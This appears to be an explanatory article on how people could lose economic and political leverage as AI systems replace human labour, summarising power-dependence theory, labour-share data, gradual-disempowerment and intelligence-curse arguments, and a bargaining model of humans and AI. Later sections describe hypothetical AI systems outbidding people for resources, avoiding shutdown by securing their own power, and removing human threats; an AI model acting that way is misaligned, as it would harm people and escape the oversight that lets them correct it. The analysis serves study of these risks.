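# Reciprocity and dependence between people and AI systems: what happens when people can contribute less to the systems they rely on

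## What it means for a system to need people

The study of reciprocity and dependence between people and artificial intelligence (AI) systems concerns how people's influence over economies and governments would change if machines came to supply what people used to supply. Until now every economy has run on human work, and every state has drawn its taxes, officials and soldiers from a human population. A number of economists, political scientists and AI researchers think this dependence on people is a large part of why ordinary people have had any bargaining power. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, people would still rely on economies and states for food, income and protection, but those economies and states would mostly no longer need them.

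Schooling is an ordinary example of people and governments needing each other. People with more schooling tend to earn more and so pay more income tax and social contributions, which gives a government a financial reason to fund schools even if it has no interest in children. *Public returns from education*, published by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly rich countries, estimates that the average member government gains about $127,000, after its own costs, for each man who completes tertiary education and $60,600 for each woman. For upper secondary school, the gains are about $44,600 for each man and $13,700 for each woman.

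That reason depends on governments taxing work, which they do heavily. The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) puts personal income tax at 23.7% of the average member's tax revenue in 2023 and social security contributions at 25.5%, compared with 11.9% for taxes on company profits. People also pay income tax on dividends, rents and pensions, but in an OECD (2025) breakdown of the tax by source for 29 countries, employees' pay was the largest source in every one and supplied at least 60% of the total in all but five. That share fell in most countries between 2011 and 2023. Even so, higher labour taxes pushed total tax revenue to a record 34.1% of gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything a country produces) in 2024 (OECD, 2025). Chile is an exception to the reliance on taxing work, raising only about 15% of its tax revenue from personal income tax and social contributions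 together, and over 40% from value added tax.

### Power as the other side's dependence

The best-known account of why need brings influence comes from sociology. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or a group "powerful" without saying over whom. Someone may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so power has to belong to the relation between two parties. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance from B that A could overcome, whether or not A ever tries. He then set it equal to B's dependence on A:

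P(A over B) = D(B on A), and P(B over A) = D(A on B).

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants something that A controls. It falls as the same thing becomes easier to get elsewhere, allowing for what B would have to give up to go elsewhere. Emerson called the difference between the two sides' power a power advantage. If both depend on each other equally, neither has an advantage, but each may still have a great deal of power over the other.

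Emerson's running example is two children, A and B, who have only each other to play with and take turns choosing the game. Then C moves into the neighbourhood and befriends A but not B. B is as good a playmate as before and just as keen to play, but A now needs B less, and Emerson predicted that A would slowly come to dominate. In most arguments about AI, the AI system is in C's position.

Emerson also described how the weaker party can reduce the imbalance. B can want less of what A offers, find it elsewhere, or give A a new reason to value the relation, such as status. B can also join with others so that A has no alternative, as in Emerson's example of organised labour. If every worker in a trade belongs to a union, the employer has nobody else to hire. Because machines cannot join a union, this works much less well when the employer can use them instead of workers.

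Emerson did not specify how want and availability combine into a measure of dependence. Here it is enough to define dependence as how much one party would lose if another stopped cooperating with it. Leverage is the ability to get better terms by withholding something the other party needs or by harming it.

### One partner or a whole population

Reciprocity in the strict sense is a relation in which each side gives something the other values and keeps giving because it receives. The two children have such a relation, but a taxpayer and a treasury do not quite. The OECD defines taxes as "unrequited" payments because what people get from the government is not normally in proportion to what they paid. A country needs its electricians as a group, but nobody at the treasury would notice if one emigrated.

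A system can need a population while hardly needing any one member of it. Emerson asked why a society ranks physicists above plumbers. He suggested that physics might matter more or that physicists might be harder to replace, and he thought replaceability had shaped the ranking most. Most people are at least as easy to replace as the plumber, so they can threaten very little alone and get leverage by acting together.

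People a system needs can also benefit without making threats. A school gets built because an educated workforce is profitable, and no parent has to bargain for it. Such benefits even reach people who supply nothing themselves. A city that lays water pipes to keep its workers healthy also supplies water to its pensioners. This arrangement is looser than reciprocity and easy to overlook because nobody negotiated it.

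The argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) rests on a related distinction between two kinds of influence that people have over economies and states. People exert the first kind deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They have the second kind without exercising it, because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit said that states need citizens because citizens pay taxes and serve in the military.

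The two kinds of influence are hard to separate. A strike is deliberate, but it hurts only an employer who needs the strikers. Shoppers influence production by spending money that most of them earned by working. Voting looks different, since the law counts a vote whether or not the voter is useful to anyone. People disagree about how much the law would be worth if nobody needed the voters.

### A worker and a firm

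A simple example helps show the effect of losing leverage. Suppose a worker and a firm together make 100. The firm could make 40 without this worker, and the worker could make 20 without this firm. These amounts are their fallback positions, called disagreement points in bargaining theory, which are what each party gets if bargaining fails. They add up to 60, so a deal creates a gain of 40. If the worker and the firm split that gain equally, each gets 20 more than its fallback position, which gives the worker 40.

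If machines raise what the firm can make alone to 75, a deal adds only 5, even though the worker is as skilled as ever and the pair still make 100. The worker gets half of that gain on top of the fallback of 20, for a total of 22.5. If machines have also taken the other jobs this worker might have found, the worker's fallback drops to 5. The gain from a deal then rises to 20, but the worker ends up with only 15.

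| | Firm alone | Worker alone | Gain from a deal | Worker gets | Firm gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machines | 40 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Machines replace most of the worker's contribution | 75 | 20 | 5 | 22.5 | 77.5 |
| Machines also take the worker's other options | 75 | 5 | 20 | 15 | 85 |

In the last row, the worker accepts 15 from the firm, although before the machines they could have made 20 by working elsewhere. Both sides still gain from the deal compared with their fallback positions. That is a weak assurance, because a person can gain in that sense and still fall far below the pre-AI baseline, meaning how well off people were before AI. For this worker, that baseline was 40.

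Equal splitting is an assumption, but it follows here from a rule proposed by the mathematician John Nash, in which bargainers settle on the division that maximises the product of their gains over their fallback positions. Mohseni (2026) uses this rule in a formal model of people and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. In the top row, the product is (w − 20) × (60 − w), where w is the worker's pay. It peaks at 400 when w = 40; paying the worker 45 would give only 375. A variant of the rule lets one side take a larger share of the gain. If the firm took three quarters of it, the worker would get 30, then 21.25, then 10, so pay would still fall from row to row.

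The equal split sets pay halfway between the least the worker will accept, which is the fallback position, and the most the firm will pay, which is the difference the worker makes. That difference measures the firm's dependence on the worker in money. It is 60 in the top row (100 less 40) and 25 in the other two, so pay is (20 + 60)/2 = 40, then (20 + 25)/2 = 22.5, then (5 + 25)/2 = 15. If the firm could make more than 80 alone while the worker could still make 20 elsewhere, the two would do better apart and there would be no deal.

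Total output alone therefore does not determine the worker's pay. If machines double the pair's output to 200 but the firm would still make only 75 without the worker, the worker's pay rises from 22.5 to 72.5, because the machines have made the worker more valuable. If the firm could make 175 alone, the worker's pay stays at 22.5 even though output has doubled. Much of the disagreement about AI and wages is about which of these cases is coming.

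The same calculation shows how a worker's ability to impose a cost on the firm affects pay. Suppose the worker in the middle row could picket the gates at no personal expense, cutting what the firm makes alone from 75 to 55. Pay would rise from 22.5 to 32.5, even though the firm needs the worker's labour no more than before.

### The labour share

In the table, the worker's part of the joint product drops from 40% to 15% while the worker keeps the same job. The equivalent for a whole country is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to people for work rather than to owners of capital such as buildings, machines and company shares. The International Labour Organization series in Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026) adds employees' wages, benefits and employer social contributions to an estimate of what the self-employed earn by working,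 then divides the total by GDP.

Published figures for labor's share of income disagree partly because the pay of the self-employed has to be estimated. A shopkeeper's income is partly pay and partly a return on the shop, and the accounts don't separate the two. The choice of which total to measure pay against matters even more. DiSalvo and York, economists at the Tax Foundation, a think tank, give three figures for the United States in the second quarter of 2026 in *Capital Is Not Taking Half of America's Income* (2026). Employees' compensation was 50.4% of gross domestic income. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, which covers only businesses outside farming and makes its own estimate for proprietors, reported 53%. DiSalvo and York calculated that compensation was 68.3% of what remained after subtracting taxes on production and on company profits and the cost of replacing worn-out equipment.

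They are right that income which does not go to workers does not all go to owners. On their preferred measure, labour's share was about 69% in the late 1940s, rose to about 75% in the 1970s and has since come back down, so today's level has a precedent. But on the same measure, income that clearly belongs to capital rose from about 13% to 22.6% over the whole period. More than half of that rise has come since 2000, with the biggest jump in 2020 and 2021, before the current AI tools came out. The Bureau's series is still falling. FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) shows it fell 1.6%, or a little under one percentage point, over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

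None of these series measures need directly. Farms need harvest workers, but can pay them little if many people can do the picking. A low labour share may mean that machines have replaced people, or only that employers can easily replace one worker with another.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

A labour share near zero would not by itself make people poor, since they might live on dividends or state payments. Kulveit and colleagues therefore distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, by which they mean people losing the ability to command resources or influence outcomes.

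Under relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, while their role in economic decisions shrinks. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while the share of its income that people control, from whatever source, falls from 60% to 10%. At constant prices, people can buy two thirds more than before, but they direct only a tenth of the economy instead of most of it. The political equivalent is a country with low crime and good services where elections continue but decide less and less.

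Absolute disempowerment means that people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that is rich by standard measures. In one mechanism that Kulveit and colleagues describe, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become more expensive even as output grows. The example above assumed steady prices, but if prices rose this way, an income of 100 might buy less food and housing than 60 once did. The political equivalent is a state that no longer respects basic freedoms.

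### Where the positions part

The extreme case of economies and states no longer needing people is full automation, in which machines can do every economically valuable task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Some economists doubt that full automation would end well-paid human work, even if machines were better at everything. If human work stays well paid, there is much less reason to worry about people losing leverage.

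How much AI threatens people's rights depends partly on why people gained them. If workers and soldiers won the vote because rulers needed them, the vote may be at risk once rulers no longer do. The threat is smaller if rights came more from moral conviction or conflicts among elites.

The history of how rights began does not settle whether they can outlast a system's need for the people who hold them, since a law can survive the conditions that produced it. People who expect to live on shares or a public income in an automated economy, or who trust in the vote, are counting on courts and governments to honour their rights when they have little to withhold. Pensioners offer some encouragement because they already vote and draw incomes without working, but they do so in countries where most other adults still work.

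## The view that people keep influence only while they are needed

Some writers doubt that courts and governments would honour those rights for long. They think votes and laws would lose much of their force once economies and states no longer needed people. Three works from the first four months of 2025 make the fullest case for this view. In all three, people could lose influence without AI systems rebelling, because companies and governments would go on choosing whatever gets things done best, and that would increasingly be machines.

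### Six claims about gradual loss

Kulveit and colleagues organise *Gradual Disempowerment* around six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep them that way partly on purpose and partly just by being needed.
3. If AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
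4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Economies, states and cultures affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If all of them drift far enough, the result will be disempowerment, possibly of the absolute kind.

Gambling is one example of how AI could worsen an existing problem. A gambling company may earn much of its money from customers who cannot stop. Its staff can find only some of these people, and some staff have qualms about looking for them. An AI system set to raise revenue might find them very effectively, without those qualms.

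AI researchers use "alignment" to mean how far an AI system acts on what people want. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the term to institutions, so an economy is aligned to the extent that it produces what people want. In *Position*, the version they published at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, they stress that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough. A perfectly obedient system will still help a company replace its staff if the company wants that.

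### Economy, state and culture

When AI can do a job as well as a person for less money, employers hire fewer people or pay them less. People then have less to spend, so they lose some of their say over what companies make. A bakery that sells to households has to make what households like. If most spending came from companies buying computing power, electricity and machinery, producers would design their products for companies.

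People also direct production inside companies, as managers, engineers and buyers. They can object to a product they think is dangerous, or deliberately work slowly on it. A company that leaves these decisions to AI loses that check.

People could begin to lose influence while nearly everyone still has a job. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI chatbots, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI working alone. If the teams were cheaper, businesses would choose them even if the human members had let the assistants' values crowd out their own. More of the economy's work would then stop reflecting what people care about.

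For the state, Kulveit and colleagues look at taxes, security forces and law. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has little financial reason to make sure its citizens are represented. Governments have also needed people to enforce their orders. Because soldiers may refuse to fire on a crowd, a ruler has to keep enough of the public content. Automated police would remove that need. Politicians might also come to rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, then to draft those laws, and eventually to explain what the law is. People would still vote, and ministers would still sign laws, though they would understand less and less of what they were signing.

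The argument about culture is looser. Until now people have written the songs, news and stories that shape their opinions, and kept one another company. If AI supplied most of this, people would decide how much power to give AI while getting much of their information and friendship from it.

### Why holding back might not pay

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a company or country that keeps people involved despite the pressure to automate will eventually lose its place to competitors that automate.

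*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), a series of essays, illustrates this with an imaginary company in 2030. A new AI system does any task 20% faster and 10% better than the company's junior employees. For each job it does, it costs $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than a junior employee. A company that keeps 100 junior employees therefore spends at least $5 million a year on work that a rival using the AI gets for $1 million. The rival can cut its prices or spend the savings on something else.

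Drago and Laine expect most companies to replace workers gradually, rather than through mass sackings on the day such a system appears. Companies would first hire fewer beginners, then use a recession or a bad quarter as an occasion for layoffs, and then repeat the process further up the hierarchy as the systems improved. Drago and Laine call this pyramid replacement and accept that regulation, unions and cautious investors could slow it down.

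Drago and Laine make a similar argument about states, borrowing an example from the political scientists McInnes and colleagues. Bronze was scarce, so only a small class of charioteers could fight with it, and that class dominated. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so armies grew, power spread more widely and economic inequality fell. Drago and Laine think industrial technology also gave an advantage to countries with free and educated people. If AI gives countries an advantage for something else, a state that keeps investing in its people will bear a cost that its rivals avoid.

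The strength of this pressure is uncertain. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the nonprofit Forethought, argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that it must be weighed concretely against people's self-interested reasons for not losing control. A made-up case suggests it could be mild. Suppose two countries have automated economies. The first reinvests 40% of its output and grows 20% a year. The second spends 2% of its first year's output on supporting its people, reinvests 38% and grows 19% that year. If the amount of support stays fixed, it soon becomes a trivial share of output, and the first country never gets more than about 5% ahead. If support grows in step with output, the first country's economy is about 18% larger after 20 years and the gap keeps growing.

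On those assumptions, competition threatens people's share of a growing economy much more than their basic standard of living. Land is the exception because its supply does not grow with output, so machines may outbid people for it.

### How losses in the economy and the state reinforce each other

Lower pay would leave governments with much less money, because personal income tax and social contributions together supply about half of the average OECD member's tax revenue. If employees' pay halved and tax rates stayed the same, the average government would lose roughly a fifth of its revenue while more people needed its help.

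If the government made up the loss only by taxing company profits, the share of its revenue from those profits would have to rise from 11.9% to about 32%. For comparison, Drago and Laine put oil's share of Norway's state revenue at about 30%. They suggest that such a shift from taxing people to taxing AI companies would be a sign that the danger they describe had arrived.

A government that relied so heavily on a few companies would have to keep them reasonably happy. Those companies would want fewer obstacles to replacing workers, and the government would have less reason to refuse. Replacing more workers would lower wages further and make the government rely on the same companies even more. In *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues add that companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and use that influence to become wealthier.

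People without wages would depend more on the state for their income, while the state would need them less. In Emerson's terms, both changes would increase the state's power advantage. People would also have less money to spend on ways of objecting, such as unions, campaigns and newspapers. A government could then threaten to withhold their income, much as they could once threaten to withhold their work.

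The same connections could also protect people. If voters taxed AI profits early and generously, households would have money to spend and to put into politics, which would help them defend the tax. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would hold. Protecting jobs gives companies that gain from automation a reason to lobby harder, and AI could help states and companies shape opinion in ways that make it difficult for people to organise. These are good reasons to expect political conflict, but they do not show who would win. The outcome would depend heavily on whether voters acted while most of them were still earning.

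### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine give two reasons why powerful organisations look after ordinary people. The first is that people bring them a return, usually as taxes or profits. The second is that people can endanger an organisation's hold on power by voting or credibly threatening revolt.

States have reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts because people bring them a return. Companies behave similarly when they need staff who are hard to find. Silicon Valley firms have offered programmers free meals and done their laundry. Doing laundry probably adds little to revenue directly, but it might stop a programmer from leaving for a competitor.

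If AI did the work, investing in people would no longer bring this return. Drago and Laine compare the result to a rentier state, which gets most of its income from a resource such as oil rather than from taxing its people's work. Rentier states vary widely in how they treat their people, but Drago and Laine think the underlying incentive is to neglect them. They call the AI version the intelligence curse and expect it to be stronger.

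An oil state still needs people to run its ministries, army and other industries, but AI and robots might take over all of that work. Oil also runs out, so even a comfortable oil state has reason to prepare its people for other work, whereas AI would keep improving. Drago and Laine also expect AI to help governments spot nearly every serious threat to their rule, and cheap autonomous drones might defeat any armed uprising. An autocrat would then have less need to buy off the public.

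They argue that a job isn't safe just because customers will always want a human to do it. Most parents would probably prefer a human teacher, but a government that gains nothing from an educated workforce has less reason to fund the school, and parents without wages cannot pay the fees.

People with rare talent would lose leverage too. Today even a rich investor has to find a gifted founder or scientist, persuade them to join and put up with their opinions. An AI scientist can be copied, so anyone who can pay for the computing power can have one. Drago and Laine therefore expect money to buy results more easily than ever, while people who start without money find it harder to rise. They worry about a society in which a family's position depends for generations on what its members owned, or whom they knew, when AI took over the work.

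This argument is mostly about people no longer bringing a return, which would not by itself stop them from voting a government out. Drago and Laine recognise this. They credit Norway's success with oil to the strong democracy it already had, and they think democracy is probably necessary for escaping the curse. To show that established democracies are in danger, they also have to show that governments with less reason to invest in people would weaken elections or learn to ignore them. Their case for this rests mainly on the long-run effect of incentives and the recent decline of freedom around the world. The argument is considerably stronger for autocracies.

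### Who would be left to buy anything

Companies need customers, and people without wages make poor ones. It might seem that an economy could not abandon the public without ruining itself.

Drago and Laine answer that demand would continue, though it need not come from the public. States want territory and security. Rich people might want to settle Mars, explore the oceans or merely protect their position. Companies could sell one another land, energy, computing power and robots. A café chain would fail as its customers ran out of money, but an energy company might do better than ever. In the extreme case, much of the economy could run in loops that bypass human consumers.

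This describes where an economy could end up, since production follows whoever has money to spend, but getting there would be harder. Many large companies now depend on household spending and would lose a great deal if it collapsed, so they would share an interest in keeping households solvent, perhaps through public payments. A single company could do little by keeping its own workers, because they would spend most of their pay elsewhere. Companies would have to press for a general solution, and those that sell mainly to other companies would have little reason to join in.

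### Concentration and the end of mutual dependence

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) describes a worst case, which he treats as a tail risk, an unlikely but terrible outcome. He accepts that AI might instead bring great abundance and freedom. His subject is "Humans vs Humans", not a conflict between humans and machines. He asks who will control the people who control AI, if people do keep it under control.

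In his scenario, the United States wants to stay ahead of China, and rich countries with ageing populations need growth to pay for pensions and healthcare. Their governments are in a hurry, so they exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy, privacy and intellectual property. Later they fund the companies, favour some over others and guard their models as state secrets. With this backing, the companies can raise money cheaply and use it to enter energy, chips and other industries.

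AI providers can also extract more money from businesses they do not own. Once a firm has dismissed its accountants and rebuilt its operations around an AI service, the provider can raise the price, because the firm's alternatives are now to use an inferior AI system or rehire people it no longer has room for. Carvalho notes that this depends on the leading providers acting together, since otherwise the firm could switch between them.

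In this scenario, AI providers would gain leverage that workers used to have. They could cut off a country's access to AI, much as workers could call a national strike. They could also secretly give a disfavoured firm worse service, which the firm might find hard to prove. Governments that had lost income tax revenue would have to negotiate new taxes with the industry, and Carvalho expects the industry to gain a say in how the money is spent. Countries outside the United States would be weaker still, because American companies could shift their profits out of reach.

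Cheap AI would weaken this part of the argument. Carvalho thought cheap AI had become more likely after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, which suggested that developers could build advanced AI for much less than people had assumed. If any country or small firm could run such systems, a few providers could not demand whatever they wanted from everyone else. But he thinks people with capital would still stop needing people without capital, whoever supplied the AI.

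Carvalho compares this with feudalism, which he considers less extreme. A feudal lord was far richer and more powerful than his peasants, but he could not grow his own food. He relied on a steward, a clerk, a butcher and a blacksmith. He also lived among them and owed them certain customary duties, whereas an owner of capable robots would not have to live among anyone.

He gives the example of a family that owns a car factory. Today the family sells cars and spends the profit on food, clothes, cooks and gardeners, and the state collects corporate, income, payroll and consumption taxes. With advanced robots, the family could convert the factory to make household robots, which would grow food and cotton on the family's land. The family would hire nobody and sell nothing, so the state would have no transactions to tax. If many rich families did this, GDP could fall even while they lived as well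 as before.

Under those conditions, Carvalho sees no incentive for the elite to pay for public schools, healthcare or a universal basic income. Ordinary people would matter only as customers, until their savings ran out. He does not expect the elite to support them out of moral commitment, because people who never meet lose the sense of belonging to one society. He also thinks this could happen without a conspiracy, since each step could look like a sensible adjustment to the new economy.

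The self-sufficient family is the least convincing part of Carvalho's argument. Even with excellent robots, a family would need chips, metals and medicines that no estate could produce alone. Carvalho allows for this by suggesting that rich families might trade critical resources only among themselves. A government could tax that trade if it was still strong enough, so the outcome depends as much on the state's strength as on what the robots can do.

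### Who ends up with the power

The three works differ on who would end up with power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, people in general, potentially including presidents and chief executives, lose control as AI systems come to run institutions for the institutions' own ends. Drago and Laine expect power to go to states, AI companies and owners of capital, with humans probably in charge for at least a while. Carvalho expects a small human elite to hold power.

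Davidson disputes that everyone would lose. He can imagine it happening even if AI does what it should, but he guesses it is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The basic difficulty with the idea is that if AI systems follow their owners' wishes, the owners should notice that they are losing control and give different instructions.

A defender of Kulveit and colleagues could answer that most AI systems would work for organisations. A minister who cannot follow the ministry's AI is in a poor position to overrule it, and a chief executive who insists on making every decision may lose to a competitor who does not. British monarchs still give their assent to laws, but none has refused since 1708. The comparison is limited because Parliament won much of its power openly, through civil war and revolution. Overall, Davidson's objection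 is a reason to think the people at the top are less likely to lose control, but it offers little reassurance to everyone else.

The works also differ on how bad the loss would be. Kulveit and colleagues allow for both relative and absolute disempowerment. Drago and Laine's best case without a change of course is a world like a much richer, more unequal and more static Norway, where everyone lives well but few can change anything. In a worse case, a hereditary class of AI trillionaires holds nearly unchecked power, and in the worst, humanity dies out. Carvalho focuses on absolute loss, with most people destitute or dead. He also thinks growth might not surge, while Drago and Laine expect unparalleled production that most people may not share in.

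### What the argument takes for granted

Much of the technology in this argument is assumed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a sociological critique, observes that gradual scenarios presuppose uninterrupted progress in AI. Drago and Laine support this assumption with rising AI test scores, and Carvalho presents his scenario as conditional on rapid progress. But the full argument also requires that machines become cheaper than people at nearly everything, including physical work, and that people have nothing else that others would pay for.

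The works argue more directly for a link between being needed and being treated well, though with different degrees of confidence. In *Position*, Kulveit and colleagues say that institutions have reliably served human interests only because they needed human participation. Drago and Laine also credit Enlightenment ideas and growing wealth, which made helping the poor affordable, but they argue that incentives have mattered most in the long run.

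Carvalho's argument relies heavily on elites' fear of unrest. He cites research suggesting that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries to prevent riots and strikes. Rioters, unlike strikers, can do damage even when nobody needs their work, so he has to argue separately that AI would make unrest less dangerous to elites. He points to surveillance and to virtual entertainment so absorbing that people lose interest in protesting.

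The least developed step in the argument is from having no reason to help people to letting them starve. In a very rich economy, keeping everyone alive might cost little, so indifference alone may not explain mass destitution. The clearest mechanism is still the bidding for land, energy and materials that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Carvalho suggests that an elite might see no reason for other people to exist once machines could provide the same services more efficiently. That would explain why the elite stopped employing other people, but it would have a motive to harm them only if it also feared them or wanted the resources they used.

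## A bargaining model of people and AI systems

An elite or an AI system that wanted the resources people use would gain by pushing them aside, unless it also needed something from them. Mohseni uses a model to weigh these two motives and test the hope that people and AI will go on needing each other, so that both keep benefiting. Mohseni calls this mutualism, the biological term for a relationship that benefits two species. In the model, mutual need protects people only while AI depends on them heavily. Once it no longer does, people stay as well off as they were before AI only if they can seriously harm it or it cares about them.

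The two parties are the human population and the AI population. AI systems count as a party if they act as if they pursue goals and those goals can differ from people's, even if they have no feelings. If AI remains an obedient tool, the second party is whoever controls it, and their care for everyone else replaces the AI's care for people in the model. The model can therefore describe both Carvalho's small elite and institutions that AI systems run for the institutions' own ends.

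### The parts of the model

People and AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x, and the AI gets 1 − x. People's well-being is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is how productive resources are when people hold them. The formula has diminishing returns, so the first tenth of the resources helps people more than the last tenth.

Before AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their baseline well-being was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.632. AI then raises s. If it makes resources five times as productive, people can match that baseline with a fifth of them, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. In general, they need a share of 1/s.

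The AI's capability, κ (kappa), is how much it can produce towards its own goals from one unit of resources when people cooperate. People cooperate only if they get at least the share that sustains their labour and institutions. Without their cooperation, the AI's output falls to a fraction θ (theta) of what it would have been. Theta measures the AI's independence from people, from 0 if it can produce nothing without them to 1 if it can produce just as much.

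The last main quantity is α (alpha), the weight the AI gives to people's well-being, with the remaining 1 − α going to its own goals. Mohseni calls this weight "alignment". An AI with an alpha of 0 gives people resources only to get something back.

If bargaining fails, people may lose part of what they had before AI. If they would lose half of it, their fallback is about 0.316. As with the worker and the firm, a bargain guarantees them only their fallback, not their pre-AI baseline.

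### What an AI that does not care would pay

Suppose alpha is 0. Using all the resources without people's help, the AI produces κθ. If it gives people a share x and they cooperate, it produces κ(1 − x). It gains from the deal only if

κ(1 − x) > κθ, which means x < 1 − θ.

The AI will therefore give up at most 1 − θ, the fraction of its output that depends on people. Capability cancels out because a more capable AI gains more from cooperation and can do more alone, in the same proportion.

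People need more than 1/s of the resources to end up above their baseline. If s is 5, they need more than 0.2, so exchange can work only while theta is below 0.8. This assumes that sustaining human labour takes no more than a fifth of the resources. At a theta of 0.9, the AI would give people at most a tenth of the resources, which is half of what they need.

Higher productivity helps people here. If s were 50, they would need only 2% of the resources, and exchange could work until theta reached 0.98. But at a theta of 1, exchange fails however productive people become, because anything they receive is a pure loss to the AI.

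Even when a good deal is possible, people may not get it. Mohseni uses Nash's rule with a weight for each side's bargaining power, which stands for advantages such as patience and speed. When s is 5, theta is 0.5 and the human fallback is half the baseline, people with equal bargaining power get about 24% of the resources and a well-being of 0.70, which is above the baseline. If the AI has 85% of the bargaining power, they get about 13% and a well-being of 0.48.

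As the AI's bargaining power approaches 100%, it gives people only enough to keep them working, or enough to match their fallback if that is higher. If 5% of the resources were enough to keep people working and their fallback was very low, they would end up at 0.22, about a third of the baseline. This could happen even if the AI could produce nothing without them, because being indispensable gives people something to bargain with but doesn't guarantee them a good deal.

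Mohseni illustrates the transition with a path on which the AI's capability, independence and bargaining power increase together. Exchange stops keeping people above the baseline when theta is about 0.34, although a deal that is good for them remains possible until 0.67. The path is invented, so these figures are not forecasts. Even so, people could lose out while AI still depended on them for most of its output.

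Competition among AI systems for people's cooperation would help people by raising its price towards 1 − θ. The price could not go above that level, at which the winning bidder gains nothing. Comparative advantage, the principle that even a weaker producer has something worth trading, does not remove this limit, because it implies only that θ is below 1.

The most questionable assumption behind the limit of 1 − θ is that the AI could use all the resources if there were no deal. Suppose instead that people could keep half the resources from it. A fully independent AI would then produce only half as much without a deal, so it would accept any deal that left it with more than that. People could keep well over the fifth they need without supplying any labour. The model can represent this, but as a loss that people impose on the AI.

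### The cost people can impose

Losses of this kind are people's second source of leverage. Mohseni measures them as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full cooperation. The most an uncaring AI would give up is then 1 − θ plus that fraction. If θ = 1 and s = 5, people must be able to destroy or withhold more than a fifth of the AI's potential output.

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) describes a case where people's leverage over an AI might be enough to restrain it. An AI of roughly human ability that wanted only to make paperclips would have good reason not to steal, because people might catch it and switch it off. Barnett uses the case to argue for giving AI systems legal rights, so that they could get what they want through trade.

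Mohseni assumes that the fraction of an AI's potential output that people can threaten to destroy will shrink as AI becomes more capable. If people could always destroy 5 units, they would threaten half of what an AI with a capability of 10 could produce, but only a twentieth at a capability of 100. When s is 5, threatening half the output is enough to protect people, but threatening a twentieth is not.

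Some losses that people could impose on AI would grow with its capability, though. Cutting the power to a data centre stops everything inside it, so the more the AI there was producing, the more is lost. This leverage would shrink only if AI found ways to avoid being shut off, for example by running its own power stations. That seems likely for a very capable AI that controls robots, but it is a prediction about engineering and security that doesn't follow from the model.

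A relationship that rests on threats alone is not mutualism, because the AI would do better if people did not exist. The AI would also have a reason to remove the threat when it could.

### Why a powerful AI might tax people

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about an AI that is far stronger than people and places no value on their welfare. In its example, the AI wants zinc, which people own and produce. If people can punish theft without giving up too much, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't punish theft but can move to a rival AI's territory, the AI takes less of their zinc so that they will stay.

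Even an AI with no rivals has a reason not to take everything people produce, because they would then have little incentive to produce more. Suppose taking everything yields 100 this year and 10 in each later year, while taxing people yields 40 every year. Taking everything gives the AI 60 more this year but 30 less in each later year. The AI does better by taxing if it values next year's gains more than two thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects AI to be patient because it can have backup copies and no natural lifespan.

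In Thompson's bleakest case, an AI has only one chance to take anything. People could then produce just enough for themselves, leaving little worth stealing. To get more, the AI would have to pay people in advance.

All of these arguments except the threat of punishment require people to produce something the AI cannot get with fewer resources by itself. If robots could mine the zinc with less land and energy than people use, theta would be 1 in Mohseni's terms. The AI would then gain nothing by leaving people enough to carry on, and their refusal to work would not hurt it.

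Thompson asks whether people avoid catastrophe, while Mohseni asks whether they do at least as well as before AI. A heavily taxed population could avoid catastrophe and still be much worse off than before. Thompson's patient ruler behaves a lot like Mohseni's AI, which pays people just enough to keep them producing when it has nearly all the bargaining power.

### How much care people would need

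Once the AI is fully independent and people can impose no cost on it, they stay above the baseline only if it cares about them enough. To give them the share x that they need, it sacrifices κx of its own output. In return, their well-being rises from 0 to 0.632. The AI prefers this to giving them nothing only if α × 0.632 is greater than (1 − α) × κx. Rearranged, this becomes

α > κx / (κx + 0.632).

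The first three rows of the table hold human productivity at 5. In the last two, it grows as fast as the AI's capability.

| AI capability (κ) | Human productivity (s) | Share people need (x) | Lower bound on alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.76 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.97 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.997 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 | 0.76 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.002 | 0.76 |

An AI that passes this test might still prefer to give people less than the baseline. If it had all the bargaining power, it would stop giving once the loss to its own goals outweighed the value it placed on people getting a little more. For it to reach the baseline, alpha would have to be about 0.84 in the first row and 0.98 in the second.

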